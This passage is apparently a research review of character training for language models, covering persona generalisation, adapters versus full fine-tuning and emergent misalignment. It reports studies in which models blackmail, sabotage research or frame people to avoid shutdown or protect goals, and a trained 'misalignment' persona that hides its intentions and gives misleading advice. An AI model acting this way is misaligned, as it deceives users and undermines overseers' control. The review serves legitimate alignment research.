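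This is the best evidence in the study that the second stage adds something, but what it adds is less clear. Each distillation example is a single message and reply, while the introspection data include ten-turn conversations. The fully trained models had therefore practised staying in character over several turns, and had also received more than twice as much training. Practice with long conversations can't fully explain the result, because both speakers in them stayed in character, while the test requires the model to return to character after a reply that was out of character. Training a third set of models on an equal amount of ordinary in-character dialogue would show whether reflection itself matters. Maiya and colleagues say the mechanism needs deeper investigation, for instance by varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data.

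### Coherence and general ability

A robust persona is of little use if its answers are hard to read. Maiya and colleagues had GLM 4.5 Air compare pairs of answers and pick the more coherent one, given the intended traits. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table gives the share of comparisons the fully trained model won.

| Opponent | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
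|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steered model | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's result against prompting is only about one standard error (6.2 points) above an even split. Maiya and colleagues had the impression that Gemma exaggerates less than the other two models when prompted, which left less room for improvement. Steering could fail badly. When a user suggested that vaccines were a way for doctors to make money, the Llama steered to be sarcastic produced a tirade in capital letters and a single hyphenated string dozens of words long, while the trained version was sarcastic in normal sentences.

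GLM 4.5 Air was both the judge and the students' teacher. If it favours writing like its own, trained models have an advantage over prompted and steered ones, which never learned from its answers. That bias is a poor explanation for the gain from introspection in the bottom row of the table, because both models there learned from GLM 4.5 Air. The winner had then trained on millions of tokens of its own text, which would probably have diluted the teacher's style. The gain from introspection is therefore more credible than the larger margins over prompting.

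Character training might also damage a model's knowledge. Maiya and colleagues tested the three value-related personas on five standard benchmarks. The next table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points, on three of them: TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common falsehoods), ARC Challenge (school science questions), and MMLU (academic and professional subjects).

| Benchmark | Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
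|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Flourishing | −3.0 | −6.8 | +0.6 |
| | Loving | −0.5 | −7.3 | +2.7 |
| | Misalignment | −11.8 | −19.1 | −8.1 |
| ARC Challenge | Flourishing | −3.2 | +2.3 | −1.7 |
| | Loving | −0.8 | +1.5 | −1.8 |
| | Misalignment | −17.3 | −6.3 | −9.7 |
| MMLU | Flourishing | −3.3 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| | Loving | −2.1 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| | Misalignment | −13.5 | −0.6 | −3.8 |

The results mostly support Maiya and colleagues' conclusion that only "misalignment" caused notable losses. The exception is Qwen's drop of about 7 points on TruthfulQA with both benign personas, which is roughly four times its standard error. With the same personas, Qwen gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Training a model to be loving is unlikely to improve its grasp of pronouns, so changes in how Qwen handles the test format may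 explain part of both the loss and the gain.

The "misalignment" persona's lower benchmark scores may mean that the training worked. Its constitution calls for plausible advice that misleads, and the teacher gave subtly wrong answers to many general questions in the training data. The benchmarks score the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so the persona affected more than the wording of free text. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell sharply while its MMLU score barely changed, which suggests that it kept its knowledge. However, a model that had only learned to answer factual questions wrongly would show similar losses without any broader malice.

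### How much the classifier misses

Maiya and colleagues say their training changes manner more than content. In their opening example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and the sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all decline to help, each in its own voice. Content does change for some personas. When a user asked for help with an essay claiming that all music made after the 20th century is objectively bad, the original Llama supplied counterarguments, while the sycophantic version praised the idea and supplied none.

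An exaggerated persona is easier for the classifier to identify than a restrained one. Under the poetic constitution, the model should balance clarity and lyricism. When asked for the population of the United States, the fully trained poetic Llama gave a figure of 334 million amid imagery of rivers, tapestries, threads and autumn leaves. A classifier would easily identify the persona from that answer, but the answer doesn't fit the constitution very well.

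For "misalignment" the two goals conflict, because its constitution requires the model to hide its intentions. When a user asked how to assert control in a relationship, the distilled Llama presented selfish advice as healthy boundaries, while the fully trained one openly recommended "strategic manipulation techniques". Maiya and colleagues noticed this pattern in manual testing. The distilled model was subtler but often reverted to the ordinary assistant, and they leave open whether that was a failure or the persona pretending to be helpful. So introspection can raise the classifier's score while making this character less faithful to its description.

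These scores also overstate how broadly the trained behaviour applies, because all the persona tests take place in chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* found that the classifier recognised the same models' personas much less often in emails they wrote during agentic tasks.

### Replications and larger models

The main limits that Maiya and colleagues acknowledge are the risk of circularity in their model-based evaluations and the size of their models, which computing costs kept below 10 billion parameters. They also describe their capability tests as a first look that leaves out programming, creative writing and agentic work. Lambert, a co-author, is blunter about the classifier, writing in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that the method "needs more investment" and was the best available in a field with no existing evaluations. The post adds that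 a character is easy to imprint, but making the data match the developer's intentions is hard. *A list of research directions in character training* proposes tests that would go further, including scenarios in which a model has to give up one of two conflicting values from its constitution.

Others have reproduced parts of the work. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* ran the released adapters for ten of the personas on 300 ordinary chat messages and reports F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. The paper presents these as a match for the second-turn scores, but its messages opened the conversation, so the models had no earlier assistant reply to overcome. The result confirms that the personas are recognisable in normal chat, but it does not replicate the harder second-turn finding.

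*Teaching AI to Embody Characters* is a looser replication, with five new characters and 47 training runs on Llama 3.1 8B. It also changes the order of the stages, putting introspection first and DPO last. Under adversarial prompts, the share of answers that broke character fell from 65% to 35%. Without a system prompt, 84% of the trained models' answers were in character, but the base model had already scored 64%. Either the scoring was lenient or the characters, which included a curious scientist and an empathetic counsellor, were not far from the default assistant. Even so, this rough version of the recipe produced gains in the same direction as the original, at a total cost of about $50. Other groups have since adapted the pipeline. *Persona cartography*, for example, trains adapters for the Big Five personality traits. *Side Effects of Character Training* reports that most character-trained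 models take on the intended values, with some unintended changes as well.

Model family seems to matter at least as much as size. Lambert's post describes Qwen's personality as more rigid and harder to train away, which fits its lower second-turn score. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* found the same difference between families with newer models and a different method, in which each model learned from a prompted copy of itself. Gemma models with 12 and 31 billion parameters nearly matched their prompted teachers on the main test, while Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion improved early and then levelled off.

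*Does model size matter?* contains the only direct test of the original recipe on a much larger model. It trained the sycophantic persona into Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Trait ratings from before and after training had a rank correlation of 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.70 for the larger one, so the larger model had changed less. The revealed-preference test ran for only 2,000 rounds, or about 28 per trait, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The resulting noise lowers both correlations, and the comparison covers only one persona.

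The written answers are consistent with this. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat, the trained 8B model agreed. The 70B model had picked up a sycophant's flattery but not the willingness to agree with anything. It lavishly praised the user's curiosity and then explained that the Earth is an oblate spheroid.

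## Does a trained persona carry over to new subjects and new formats?

Maiya and colleagues trained their personas on a broad mix of chat messages and tested them on more chat messages, so their results can't show whether a persona learned on one subject will appear on another, or whether it persists outside chat. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether personas carry over to new subjects in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and one each from Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba. In each run, they used SFT to train a persona on one subject, then measured how often it appeared on that subject and on others.

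The training data for the unsafe persona covered either medical advice or extreme sports. In one sports example, a learner asks which skateboarding tricks to try first, and the answer recommends big flights of stairs and no protective gear. The tests covered both subjects, plus cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. The sycophantic persona was trained on either law or medicine, and its tests covered both, plus finance, security and sport.

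### One line for each pair of subjects

Percentages are hard to compare near 0 and 100%, because a persona that already appears in 95% of answers can gain at most 5 percentage points. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore convert each rate with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. Rates of 0 and 100% have no finite probit, so they add half an answer to the persona's count and one answer to the total. If none of 256 answers is unsafe, for example, the adjusted rate is 0.5/257, or about 0.2%, and its probit is about −2.9.

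For each pair of subjects, they then fit a straight line:

probit(rate on the new subject) = a + b × probit(rate on the training subject)

The intercept a sets the rate on the new subject when the rate on the training subject is 50%. The slope b measures how much of any further increase carries over. With a slope of 0.63, which is within the reported range, and an invented intercept of −0.5, a 50% rate on the training subject (a probit of 0) makes the right-hand side −0.5, which corresponds to a rate of about 31% on the new subject. If more training raises the rate on the training subject to 84%, the right-hand side becomes −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.99, or about 0.12, and the rate on the new subject rises to about 55%. At 98% on the training subject, the new subject reaches about 79%.

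The main analysis has 14 pairs of subjects, ten for the unsafe persona and four for the sycophantic one. In every pair, a single line through the results of all five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates (R² ≥ 0.9). This regularity is striking because the models have different makers and one, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture. But part of the close fit comes from the wide range of training settings. The researchers varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of a million, so some runs barely changed the model and others changed it a great deal. Over such a range, any two rates that both rise with training will be strongly correlated.

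In a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its rates from a line fitted to the other four. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for the unsafe persona. When they fitted a line to each model separately, the medians were 0.97 for sycophancy and 0.93 for the unsafe persona. The unsafe persona therefore spreads predictably within one model, but the line differs somewhat between models.

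OLMo is the clearest exception. When the researchers trained the unsafe persona on extreme sports and tested it on medicine, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. With the invented intercept from above and a slope of 0.16, raising the sports rate from 50% to 84% would lift the medical rate only from 31% to 37%. The persona carried over far better from medicine to extreme sports, where OLMo's slope was 0.82. Part of the reason may be that the reckless sports answers often appeal to confidence and thrills, which have little place in a question about medication.

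The learning rate, the length of training and weight decay (a common method of keeping weights small) mostly moved a model along its line without changing its slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, slopes for any one subject differed by at most 0.13 across the weight-decay settings. A developer can therefore spread a persona by training harder on the same subject, but can't use these settings to confine it without also weakening it on that subject. The choice of which layers to train does make a difference for the unsafe persona.

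The line is also inconvenient for forecasting. Each pair of subjects has its own intercept and slope, so a developer has to test several fine-tuned models on both subjects before using the line to predict results for the next model. That is possible for cooking and medicine, but not for a subject that nobody thought to test.

### What the subjects had in common

Sycophancy carried over almost completely, even when training changed only a few layers. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice, so that models respond to unfamiliar subjects as if those subjects had been in the training data.

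Sycophancy may plausibly carry over to new subjects more easily than dangerous advice, since agreeing with someone is much the same act in law as in finance, while dangerous cooking advice has different content from dangerous medical advice. But the training examples allow for a simpler explanation. In both published examples, the user gives a name and then states a belief. Jason believes that the right reply to a competitor's legal threat is to send over all of the company's confidential information. David believes that people with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor. The sycophancy training and test data all came from the same source. If most of the messages follow this pattern, a model could learn to agree with whatever comes after "I believe that", and this keyword association would carry over perfectly to new subjects.

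The two-by-two design could separate these explanations. One group of questions would express false beliefs without the phrase "I believe that", such as "My brother-in-law skips his insulin when he feels fine, and I'm with him." Another would include the phrase in a request that calls for no opinion, such as a sentence to translate. A sycophantic model would agree that skipping insulin is fine in the first case and just translate the sentence in the second.

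The unsafe results are harder to explain by vocabulary. A question about fixing a roof shares few content words with one about withdrawal symptoms, so the results are good evidence that the model's behavior doesn't depend on medical words. But every test question was a request for advice in a single chat message, as in the training examples, so the model may have learned only to answer such requests badly.

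### Answers in character and answers that are merely wrong

The unsafe persona's training data consist of bad advice, so it is unclear whether what spreads is the badness of the content or the character of someone who would give such advice. Su and colleagues tried to separate the two. They collected 6,000 user questions on each of three subjects: health, careers and car maintenance. GPT-5 answered them in character as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, and a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. For comparison, the researchers used an existing set of incorrect advice written without a particular character. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these data with SFT.

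In the main comparison, models trained on the evil character's answers scored much higher on a varied set of test questions than models trained on wrong advice, both for misalignment and for the strength of the evil trait. The wrong-advice models scored close to zero on both. When Su and colleagues tested the character-trained models on subjects outside their training data, all three traits appeared, but the evil one was considerably weaker than the other two. They conclude that broad misalignment comes from learning a character and can't be explained as the spread of individual errors.

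The comparison favours the character-trained models in two ways. First, GPT-5's instructions for the evil persona asked for "overt malice", so the training answers openly display what the scores measure. Second, the misalignment score counts an answer only if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or plainly unethical acts. Answers that are merely incorrect don't count, so a model that gave wrong advice on every subject would still score near zero.

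The wrong advice does seem to have had wide effects of its own. Accuracy on the MMLU benchmark fell across the sciences, social sciences and humanities after training on wrong advice, but barely changed after training on evil answers. The fall might be general damage to the model, or the model might have learned from wrong health answers to answer other questions wrongly too. In the second case, the wrong advice generalised as error, just as the evil answers generalised as malice.

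This would also remove an apparent conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues, whose models were trained on bad medical advice and then gave unsafe answers on subjects from cooking to cybersecurity. Their judge counted an answer as unsafe if it left out a necessary warning, whether or not it showed any ill will. Training on bad advice can therefore lead a model to give bad advice on many subjects without giving it a malicious persona. The two groups also used different data sets, so the difference in scoring may not fully explain the conflict.

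A fairer comparison would be between models trained on the hallucinating persona and models trained on wrong advice, because both sets of training data contain falsehoods and differ mainly in whether the same recognisable character delivers them every time. If both sets of models were scored for fabrication in the same way on new subjects, and the hallucinating models scored far higher, the case that a consistent character makes training carry over would be much stronger. Su and colleagues have good evidence that training on answers from a consistent character produces that character on other subjects, but weaker evidence that the effects of training on wrong answers without a character don't spread.

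### From chat to email

All of these tests changed the subject and kept the chat format. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* did the opposite, using the adapters that Maiya and colleagues released. It tested ten of the eleven personas as agents, which are models that carry out a task by calling software tools over several steps. It left out the eleventh, "misalignment", because that persona's final adapters weren't accessible.

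Each run began with a long system prompt that listed the available tools and gave some background, followed by a task from the user. The model called tools with short structured requests and received simulated results. The run ended when the model sent an email. The classifier from the original study then used the body of the email to predict which persona had written it. Emails suit this purpose because they are free prose, so a persona can show even during a task.

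The three models' macro-F1 scores fell from between 0.86 and 0.94 in chat to between 0.29 and 0.55 in the emails. Before any character training, the models scored about as well as random guessing among eleven labels, which would give roughly 0.09. After the distillation stage alone, they scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Both training stages therefore had some effect on the emails, but much less than in chat, and the drop varied considerably between personas.

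If the classifier recognised every email that was fully in character and guessed at random on the rest, a macro-F1 of 0.29 would mean that about a fifth of the emails were fully in character, and 0.55 would mean about half. The same scores could come from emails that all carry a faint trace of the persona, and the classifier can't distinguish these possibilities.

The study's comparison with Maiya and colleagues' second-turn scores is mismatched, but this doesn't affect the gap between chat and email, because the study measured both itself with the same adapters and classifier.

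Unlike the chat test, the agent test had the model write an email, and do so in the middle of a tool-using task. To separate the effects of these two changes, a follow-up experiment removed the agent material from the system prompt and asked the model to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the gap between the tests came from the agent setting, and a smaller part came from the email itself. The agent setting still combines several changes. The training examples had no system prompt, so a long one full of tool descriptions is unfamiliar, as are the structured requests and simulated results that fill the conversation before the email begins.

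The classifier learned from chat answers, so it may rely on features that are common in chat and rare in emails, and miss personas that a human reader could see. The follow-up is the best evidence against this, since the classifier did better on the drafts than on the sent emails, though both were emails. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model that drafts an email for a user tends to add a remark before or after it. If the classifier also saw those remarks, some of its input was ordinary chat.

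Researchers could check this directly by describing the persona in the system prompt, having the model write emails during the same tasks, and asking people to confirm that the persona is visible. If the classifier failed on these emails too, the problem would be its training data. If it recognised the persona in them, the fine-tuned models' low scores would reflect a real loss of character.

Even a real loss of persona is not always a fault, because a persona should appear where it suits the situation. A sarcastic assistant that writes a plain email to the user's manager may be showing good judgment, since sarcasm and poetry rarely suit a business email. Losing the "loving" persona is harder to justify, because kindness towards the recipient is as appropriate in an email as in chat. But an email can be kind in its content as well as its style, and a classifier trained to tell eleven voices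 apart could easily miss kindness in the content. For the cautious financial adviser, the email's tone matters much less than whether the adviser checks the account balance before moving the money. The email test measured the models' voice but not the choices they made with their tools.

### Training on situations unlike the test

Anthropic had found a similar problem in how its commercial models acted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that place Claude in a fictional dilemma as an agent with tools. It can protect its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. The researchers believe this was enough for a model used mainly for chat, but not for one that had to act. They think that in these tests the model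 fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

In one of their experiments, which fits this account well, Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It did so much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so part of its good behaviour apparently depended on the character's name.

The researchers then compared ways to close the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after further SFT on different data, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

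| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model saw about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the test, yet improved only slightly. The examples in the third row were much more effective because the answers gave reasons. To get such answers, the researchers added instructions on ethics and values to the model's system prompt, then removed those instructions before training. The open-source recipe for character training omits its constitution from the training examples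 in the same way.

The last row is the most relevant to format. In the "difficult advice" data set, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The examples contain no tools and no temptation for the AI itself. Yet training on 3 million tokens of this data was as effective as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. The advice training also did better on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour, whereas the test-like training had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits.

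Chat training can thus change what a model does as an agent, which seems to contradict the email test. But the effect depended on the quality of the answers. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude revised each answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. The chat format and the dilemmas were the same, so something in the revised answers carried over. Kutasov and colleagues think it was the ethical reasoning.

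Maiya and colleagues' recipe doesn't include reasoned examples. A humorous answer to a question about a neighbour's dog demonstrates a manner without giving a reason for it, and there may be no principle from which a model could work out how to be humorous during a tool-using task. The two studies also differ in their models and measures. Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through Anthropic's full training before the experiment and was scored on its choices, while the small models were scored on their voice. It is still unclear whether reasoned examples would help an 8-billion-parameter model keep its persona in the email test, but this would be fairly easy to find out because the adapters and the test already exist.

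An even easier remedy may be to add unused tool descriptions to the character training data, which is worth trying if their mere presence disrupts a persona. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to copy, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests. The user's messages stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for answering them. The model's behaviour in the agent dilemmas improved faster than with the plain exercises, though the gain was small.

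### Documents about the character

A developer can also train a model on documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on generated documents discussing Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, before teaching it to chat. With a large set of these documents, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Converting the documents into questions and answers taught the model the contents of the constitution less well. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chat examples could also teach the model that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about the topic.

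Even after this training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models haven't fully adopted the character, and they found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5.

Results from OpenAI are less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, another on 230,000 in which they behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training that could have masked the effect of the documents.

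On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected, with the well-behaved one first and the badly behaved one last. The difference was smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly less close to the documents. In chat tests, the two document-trained versions scored about the same on most measures, and both did at least as well as the version without documents. When the model was tested as an agent, average scores showed no clear difference between the three versions. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says other kinds of document might work better.

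The chat results count against the claim that a model takes on the character it reads about, because stories of bad behaviour helped as much as stories of good behaviour. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents made AI alignment more prominent to the model. That could also explain some of Anthropic's gain. In their initial experiment with stories, Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on stories of good behaviour with one trained on no stories, so they can't separate the effect of the AI's good conduct from the effect of the topic. The explanation works less well for the difficult-advice data, where leaving out the revision of the answers removed most of the benefit without changing the topic. The two companies' documents were also quite different. Anthropic's described one named character in detail, while OpenAI's described various AIs in scenarios that each centred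 on a single choice.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an insider's overall judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues give an example of such narrowness. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on them.

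## Do low-rank adapters or small models limit what is learned?

The character-trained models that lost much of their voice in emails had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and their personas were all trained with low-rank adapters. Either fact might explain the loss. An adapter can change each weight matrix in only a few directions, which might be enough for a manner of speaking but not for a disposition. A small model might also contain too little information about people to predict how a cautious or loving assistant would handle an unfamiliar task.

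### Adapters and full fine-tuning on the same data

Mukherjee and colleagues found that a persona trained with a low-rank adapter spread to new subjects about as readily as one trained by updating every weight, even when the adapter had rank 1, the smallest possible. This suggests that adapters don't produce shallower personas. They trained the unsafe persona into Qwen2.5-14B with bad medical advice and tested it on five other subjects. They used full fine-tuning and adapters of eight ranks from 1 to 256, and fitted a separate line for each. The slopes for adapters and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13, the same small range they found when they varied weight decay.

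This result covers single chat replies to requests for advice. An adapter-trained persona might still break down sooner during a tool-using task or when a user challenges it.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a case where the fine-tuning method matters a great deal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure coding answers from the original work on emergent misalignment, and separately on bad and good medical advice. Both methods started from the same weights and used the same examples, batch size and number of steps. The table gives the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned on eight open-ended questions that don't mention code.

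| Training data | Rank-32 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

In four further runs of each method on insecure code, the misalignment rate averaged 3.4% with the adapter and 0.3% with the other method, although one of the four adapter runs stayed near zero. The adapter therefore produced the broader change, which is the opposite of what one would expect if adapters only taught surface habits. Misalignment also spread more at lower ranks. The rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, with one run at each rank.

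Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to learn only the narrow skill of writing flawed code. On their account, training more easily strengthens a malicious character that the model already represents and that would also write flawed code. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow skill without strengthening that character.

Their evidence for this is mixed. The adapter's weight changes lined up with the direction separating misaligned from aligned answers, at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But the researchers also predicted this pattern for a second misalignment direction, built without any of the fine-tuned models, and didn't find it. The effect of rank is also hard to separate from the amount of learning, because every rank-64 adapter fitted the training data better than every rank-1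 adapter.

Character-training data resemble the bad medical advice more than the insecure code, since nearly every answer openly displays the trait. On data of that kind, adapters and full fine-tuning gave similar results at both 14 and 32 billion parameters. With insecure code, misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so the rank effect has appeared only in the 32-billion-parameter model. These results all concern misalignment, and no matched comparison of the two methods exists for a benign persona such as caution or warmth.

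Adapters may also work poorly on some architectures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used LoRA to train eight open models on narrowly harmful data. In one model, a hybrid of a standard design and the newer Mamba design, the rate of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%, even though training converged normally. The paper suggests that LoRA has less influence on such hybrids. Full fine-tuning of the same model would show whether the adapter or the model was responsible.

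### A sweep that measured loss

In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) ran the largest search over adapter settings for a benign persona, with 405 training jobs. The aim was to train a Socratic coach that questions users instead of reassuring them. Malíčková reports that rank 16 is a threshold, below which adapters learn too little and above which they overfit.

That conclusion rests on validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts held-out answers from the same collection. The differences were small. Rank 32 reached a loss of 0.924, compared with a best of about 0.919 in the tests of training length, meaning it assigned each token about half a percent less probability on average. Malíčková didn't compare how well the different ranks produced the persona.

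The study scored the persona in the final rank-16 model only by counting words and checking whether answers ended in a question mark. Preference training cut the average answer from 95 words to about three. The share of answers that were questions was 21.4% before this training and between 12% and 32% afterwards, depending on the type of conversation. Training clearly made the model brief, but there is little sign that it made the model ask more questions. The measure also doesn't account for the quality of the questions. When a user wrote "I feel like a burden to everyone", the model's reply, "Who and what?", counted as a success.

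### Which layers the training changes

In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, rank mattered much less than the position of the trained layers. They froze most of the network and trained three consecutive layers at a time. Training the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for DIY advice, compared with 0.37 for the last three. With the same invented intercept of −0.5 as before, a model that gives unsafe answers to 98% of medical questions would do so on about 79% of DIY questions after early-layer training and about 60% after late-layer training.

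Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 cases when each model is considered separately. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers typically lowered the slope by 0.28 compared with training the whole model, more than twice the largest effect of rank or weight decay.

Training only the early layers sometimes spread the persona more than training the full model did. When OLMo was trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 with only the first three layers trained, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with only the last three. Qwen2.5-7B showed no such gain on cybersecurity, where early-layer and full-model training both had slopes of about 0.77.

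A lower slope doesn't guarantee a lower rate, because the intercepts can differ too. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore paired early-layer and late-layer runs whose rates on the training subject were within two points. Across 1,450 comparisons on new subjects, the late-layer runs' rates were typically only 2 points lower. But in the 376 comparisons where both runs showed the persona in at least half their answers on the training subject, the typical gap was 28 points. Late-layer training thus limits the persona's spread to new subjects mainly once a model has learned the persona well. About three-quarters of the comparisons come from Qwen2.5-14B, so there is less evidence for the other models.

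The choice of layers made little difference for the sycophantic persona, perhaps because its examples used fixed phrasing. Nobody has explained why depth matters for the unsafe persona. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages, so it isn't limited to personas. These results suggest that training only the last few layers is a poor choice for a developer who wants a character to appear everywhere, but this advice is based on an undesirable persona and would need testing on a benign one.

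### Adapters as trait dials

An adapter is added to the original weights, so its effect can be scaled by multiplying it by a number first. A scale of 0.5 applies half the trained change, 2 applies double, and −1 reverses it. *Persona cartography* uses this scaling to adjust how strongly a model shows each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It trained one adapter to raise each trait and another to lower it, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

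Each adapter changed its target trait more than the other traits, according to both a questionnaire and an LLM judge that read the model's answers. Reversing the adapter that raised neuroticism had much the same effect as applying the one that lowered it. The changes in personality remained strong when the researchers compressed their rank-64 adapters to rank 1, so one direction in each weight matrix can produce most of the change in a trait once training has found it. It is still unclear whether training at rank 1 from the start would find the same direction.

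Some of the change came from the training procedure. A control adapter, trained on a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits, changed how often Llama wrongly apologised when a user disputed a correct answer almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. If a study compared a trained persona only with the original model, the measured effect of the persona would include this change.

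*Personality Vector* (2025) scales the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. The scale correlated above 0.9 with the model's Big Five questionnaire score for the trait, and the trait kept growing stronger at scales above 1. These scores are based on the model's descriptions of itself, which Contreras found to be a poor guide to behaviour. The sample answers also changed, and a model with low agreeableness wrote of using people and discarding them.

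A trait that strengthens smoothly as the adapter's scale rises is not evidence of a deep persona, because the adapter could simply be making characteristic phrases more frequent. One result in *Persona cartography* is harder to explain this way, because it is a change in what the model does. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. The training description of agreeableness included altruism as well as compliance, so lowering it need not make the model refuse more.

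### Small models and large ones

The blog post *Does model size matter?* trained the sycophantic persona into an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 70-billion-parameter one, and the smaller model's trait preferences changed more. The spread of its trait ratings grew by 14.3%, compared with 5.8% for the larger model. The smaller model also shifted towards "harmonious" and away from "analytical" and "logical", which made sense for a sycophant. In the larger model, "arrogant" and "enthusiastic" rose while "confident" and "critical" fell, which fits the persona less well.

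The post concludes that small models are more malleable. But the models came from different Llama releases, 3.1 and 3.3, and the author didn't train them to the same level of sycophancy in ordinary chat before comparing them. The larger model may have resisted the persona, or the same recipe may have undertrained it. A developer could distinguish these explanations by training the larger model harder and checking whether it starts agreeing that the Earth is flat.

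Studies of emergent misalignment cover more model sizes, but their results conflict. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the damage to its alignment. Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that correlation. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, and one 20-billion-parameter model became slightly better aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship with size. Its overall susceptibility scores were 0.217 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.220 for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for Qwen3-32B.

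These results are compatible if size makes little difference among small models and matters mostly for very large ones. But an earlier finding cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* doesn't fit this explanation. After training on medical data, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B between 0 and 9%. The studies used different training data and scored different behaviours, so the conflict over these two models remains unresolved.

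Drake and Eberstadt's experiments suggest that the effect of model size depends on how plainly the examples show the character. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 24% of answers were misaligned at 7 billion parameters and 22% at 32 billion. Insecure code produced a clear effect only at 32 billion. A small model may be able to adopt a character that every example displays, but only a larger one may infer a character from flawed code. The older Qwen3 result on medical data counts against this explanation, and each of Drake and Eberstadt's medical figures comes from a single run.

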